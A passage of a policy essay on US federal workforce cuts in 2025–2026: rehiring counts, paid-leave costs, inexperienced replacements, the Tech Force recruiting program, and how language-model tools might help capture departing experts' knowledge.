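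The Brookings count probably includes people who never returned, because its examples include an Internal Revenue Service plan to bring back 700 revenue agents and officers and a State Department invitation to former foreign aid staff to apply for 800 jobs. Brookings also describes the bird flu cut as a quarter of the staff at all 58 laboratories, although the cut was to the office that coordinates them. The count also omits any unreported rehiring. It is therefore a better measure of how often the administration changed its mind than of how many experts returned.

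GAO could not tell from personnel records how many of the 127,000 people 22 agencies hired in 2025 had worked there before. It also did not ask about contractors, so its figures would leave out an economist who returned through a consulting firm.

### Who stayed away, and what the pauses cost

People who had found other work had the least reason to return. A former GSA employee who found "a great new job" after being laid off told Government Executive that he would never return to federal employment under this administration. In February 2025, Bednar warned that the haphazard layoffs had damaged the government's reputation as an employer. Returning did not necessarily restore trust. An FDA employee whom the agency had fired and rehired said that it felt "like it was all just a game to them", according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

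These are individual accounts, and neither Brookings nor GAO gives the share of people who refused an offer. Many former employees in the 2026 survey were willing to return. One of their worries may have eased in September 2026, when the administration agreed in a settlement with unions to drop its policy of mass layoffs during shutdowns (Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*).

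GSA's returning employees had spent seven months on paid leave, and the agency in some cases ran up high costs to stay in buildings whose leases it had planned to end, according to the Daily Herald's *After cost-cutting blitz, Trump administration rehires hundreds of laid-off employees*.

The deferred resignation program cost far more. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) estimates that the government spent $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion on paid leave for people in the program, or about $79,000 to $108,000 each. OPM's lower total works out to about $67,000 each. If paid leave for the roughly 20,600 people in the Partnership for Public Service's count of refilled jobs cost these average amounts, the government spent $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion on leave for people it then replaced.

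### Whom agencies hired

The replacements started an average of 1.4 grades lower on the federal pay scale than the people who had left, and about 63 percent had no federal experience. The gap in experience was wider in meteorology, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*. Agencies also hired 8,642 people between February and August 2025 into the same kinds of jobs that others were about to leave. The new hires and the departing employees were on the payroll at the same time, but the departing employees were probably on paid leave.

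OPM's *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real* replies that the Partnership matched people by broad job categories, which probably overstates how many were true replacements. OPM also defends hiring junior people and outsiders, pointing out that 44 percent of federal employees are over 50, so the government has to train successors. That is a good reason to hire young analysts, but it is a weak defense of hiring them after the people who could train them have left. The government also lost many of its newest employees in 2025. The share of employees with less than two years of experience fell from 16.2 percent to 10.3 percent, according to the Pew Research Center, partly because fewer people were hired during a hiring freeze.

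GAO's figures by occupation show how little hiring of experts some departments did. The "professional" group includes economists, statisticians and scientists, along with jobs such as engineer and veterinarian:

| Department and period | Professionals hired | Professionals who left | Hires per 100 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, late June to early October 2025 | 29 | 4,511 | 0.6 |
| Agriculture, October 2025 to early January 2026 | 61 | 387 | 16 |
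| Commerce, late June to early October 2025 | 291 | 1,022 | 28 |
| Commerce, October 2025 to early January 2026 | 321 | 490 | 66 |

In the second period, both departments came closer to replacing the professionals who left, mainly because there were far fewer of them. The figures stop in January 2026, before much of the year's recruiting. GSA's buildings service, for example, announced in April 2026 that it wanted to hire 400 people within six months.

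### Recruiting technologists

The administration's best-known recruiting program is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technology workers into agencies for two years. OPM aimed for a first group of 1,000, but only about 60 had started work by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed the slow start on lengthy onboarding. OPM says the program is going well and will reach its goal. OPM has also added a version for NASA, and the Pentagon has one called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

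Five hundred engineers would replace fewer than 3 percent of the 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees who left in 2025. They can build and maintain the AI tools that analysts use, but most could not judge a toxicity assessment. The two-year limit also suits analytic work poorly, because someone who spends the first year learning an agency's data has only one year left to use it. A House bill would give these recruits a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

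OPM has also set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. I know of no comparable goal for senior analysts.

### Why the same headcount may not restore the same judgment

Analysts do much of their checking in pairs and small groups. An office of ten has 45 possible pairs of colleagues. If five people leave and five newcomers replace them, only 10 of those pairs remain. If the same five people return, the office regains all 45. Not every pair matters, but this is one reason to prefer a returning expert to an equally qualified newcomer. It also gives an advantage to offices that called back their old staff. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was able to do so, and Jay Clayton is trying to do the same at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

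Returning analysts may also find that their outside contacts have left their jobs. An economist who used to call a contact at a shipping company about an odd figure may now have to ask a stranger who has no reason to help.

Gaps in data can be permanent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not later collect the survey prices it missed during the 2025 shutdown. If the education statistics center resumes its work on school crime in a few years, its staff will not be able to tell whether a change during the gap happened gradually or all at once.

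### What AI tools can keep

An agency can save some of what its experts know by interviewing them before they leave, storing the answers with their files and letting successors search everything with a language model. Suppose an economist who forecasts farm income lowers the estimate for one state every spring. The spreadsheets show the change but not the reason. A model could read ten years of spreadsheets, list the unexplained changes and draft a question about each. The economist might then explain that a large food processor in that state always reports late. A successor who asks about the adjustment would find this explanation.

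This works better than asking people to write down everything they know, because the questions come from decisions they made. It still misses a lot. The economist may have forgotten why one year's adjustment was larger. The processor's accountant may have shared early figures with the economist only because they had trusted each other for years. And in some years the economist may have left the estimate alone because it looked right, so the file has no adjustment to ask about.

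Under the deferred resignation program, departing experts stayed on the payroll for months, and agencies could have used some of that time to interview them. But experts who felt forced out had little reason to cooperate, and once an agency had put them on leave, it could no longer watch them work.

Better models should narrow part of the gap. Brookings acknowledges that agencies may replace some lost staff with better technology. A strong model can already rerun old code, compare past forecasts with what happened and suggest why an adjustment helped. It might also learn to flag figures the economist would have questioned, if the agency kept enough examples of good and bad ones. But several explanations may fit the same spreadsheet. The late processor and a local drought could both justify a lower estimate but would call for different adjustments next year. Paying the former economist for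 an afternoon's work may be the quickest way to find out which explanation was right.

None of the British and Australian government trials tested whether AI could stand in for a colleague who had left. An agency could test this by asking a departing expert to answer 50 questions from real work. Two newcomers would then answer the same questions, one using only the files and the other using the files, the interviews and an AI tool. The expert would mark both sets of answers without knowing whose they were. Agencies that have already lost most of their experts could still run the test with the next ones who plan to retire.
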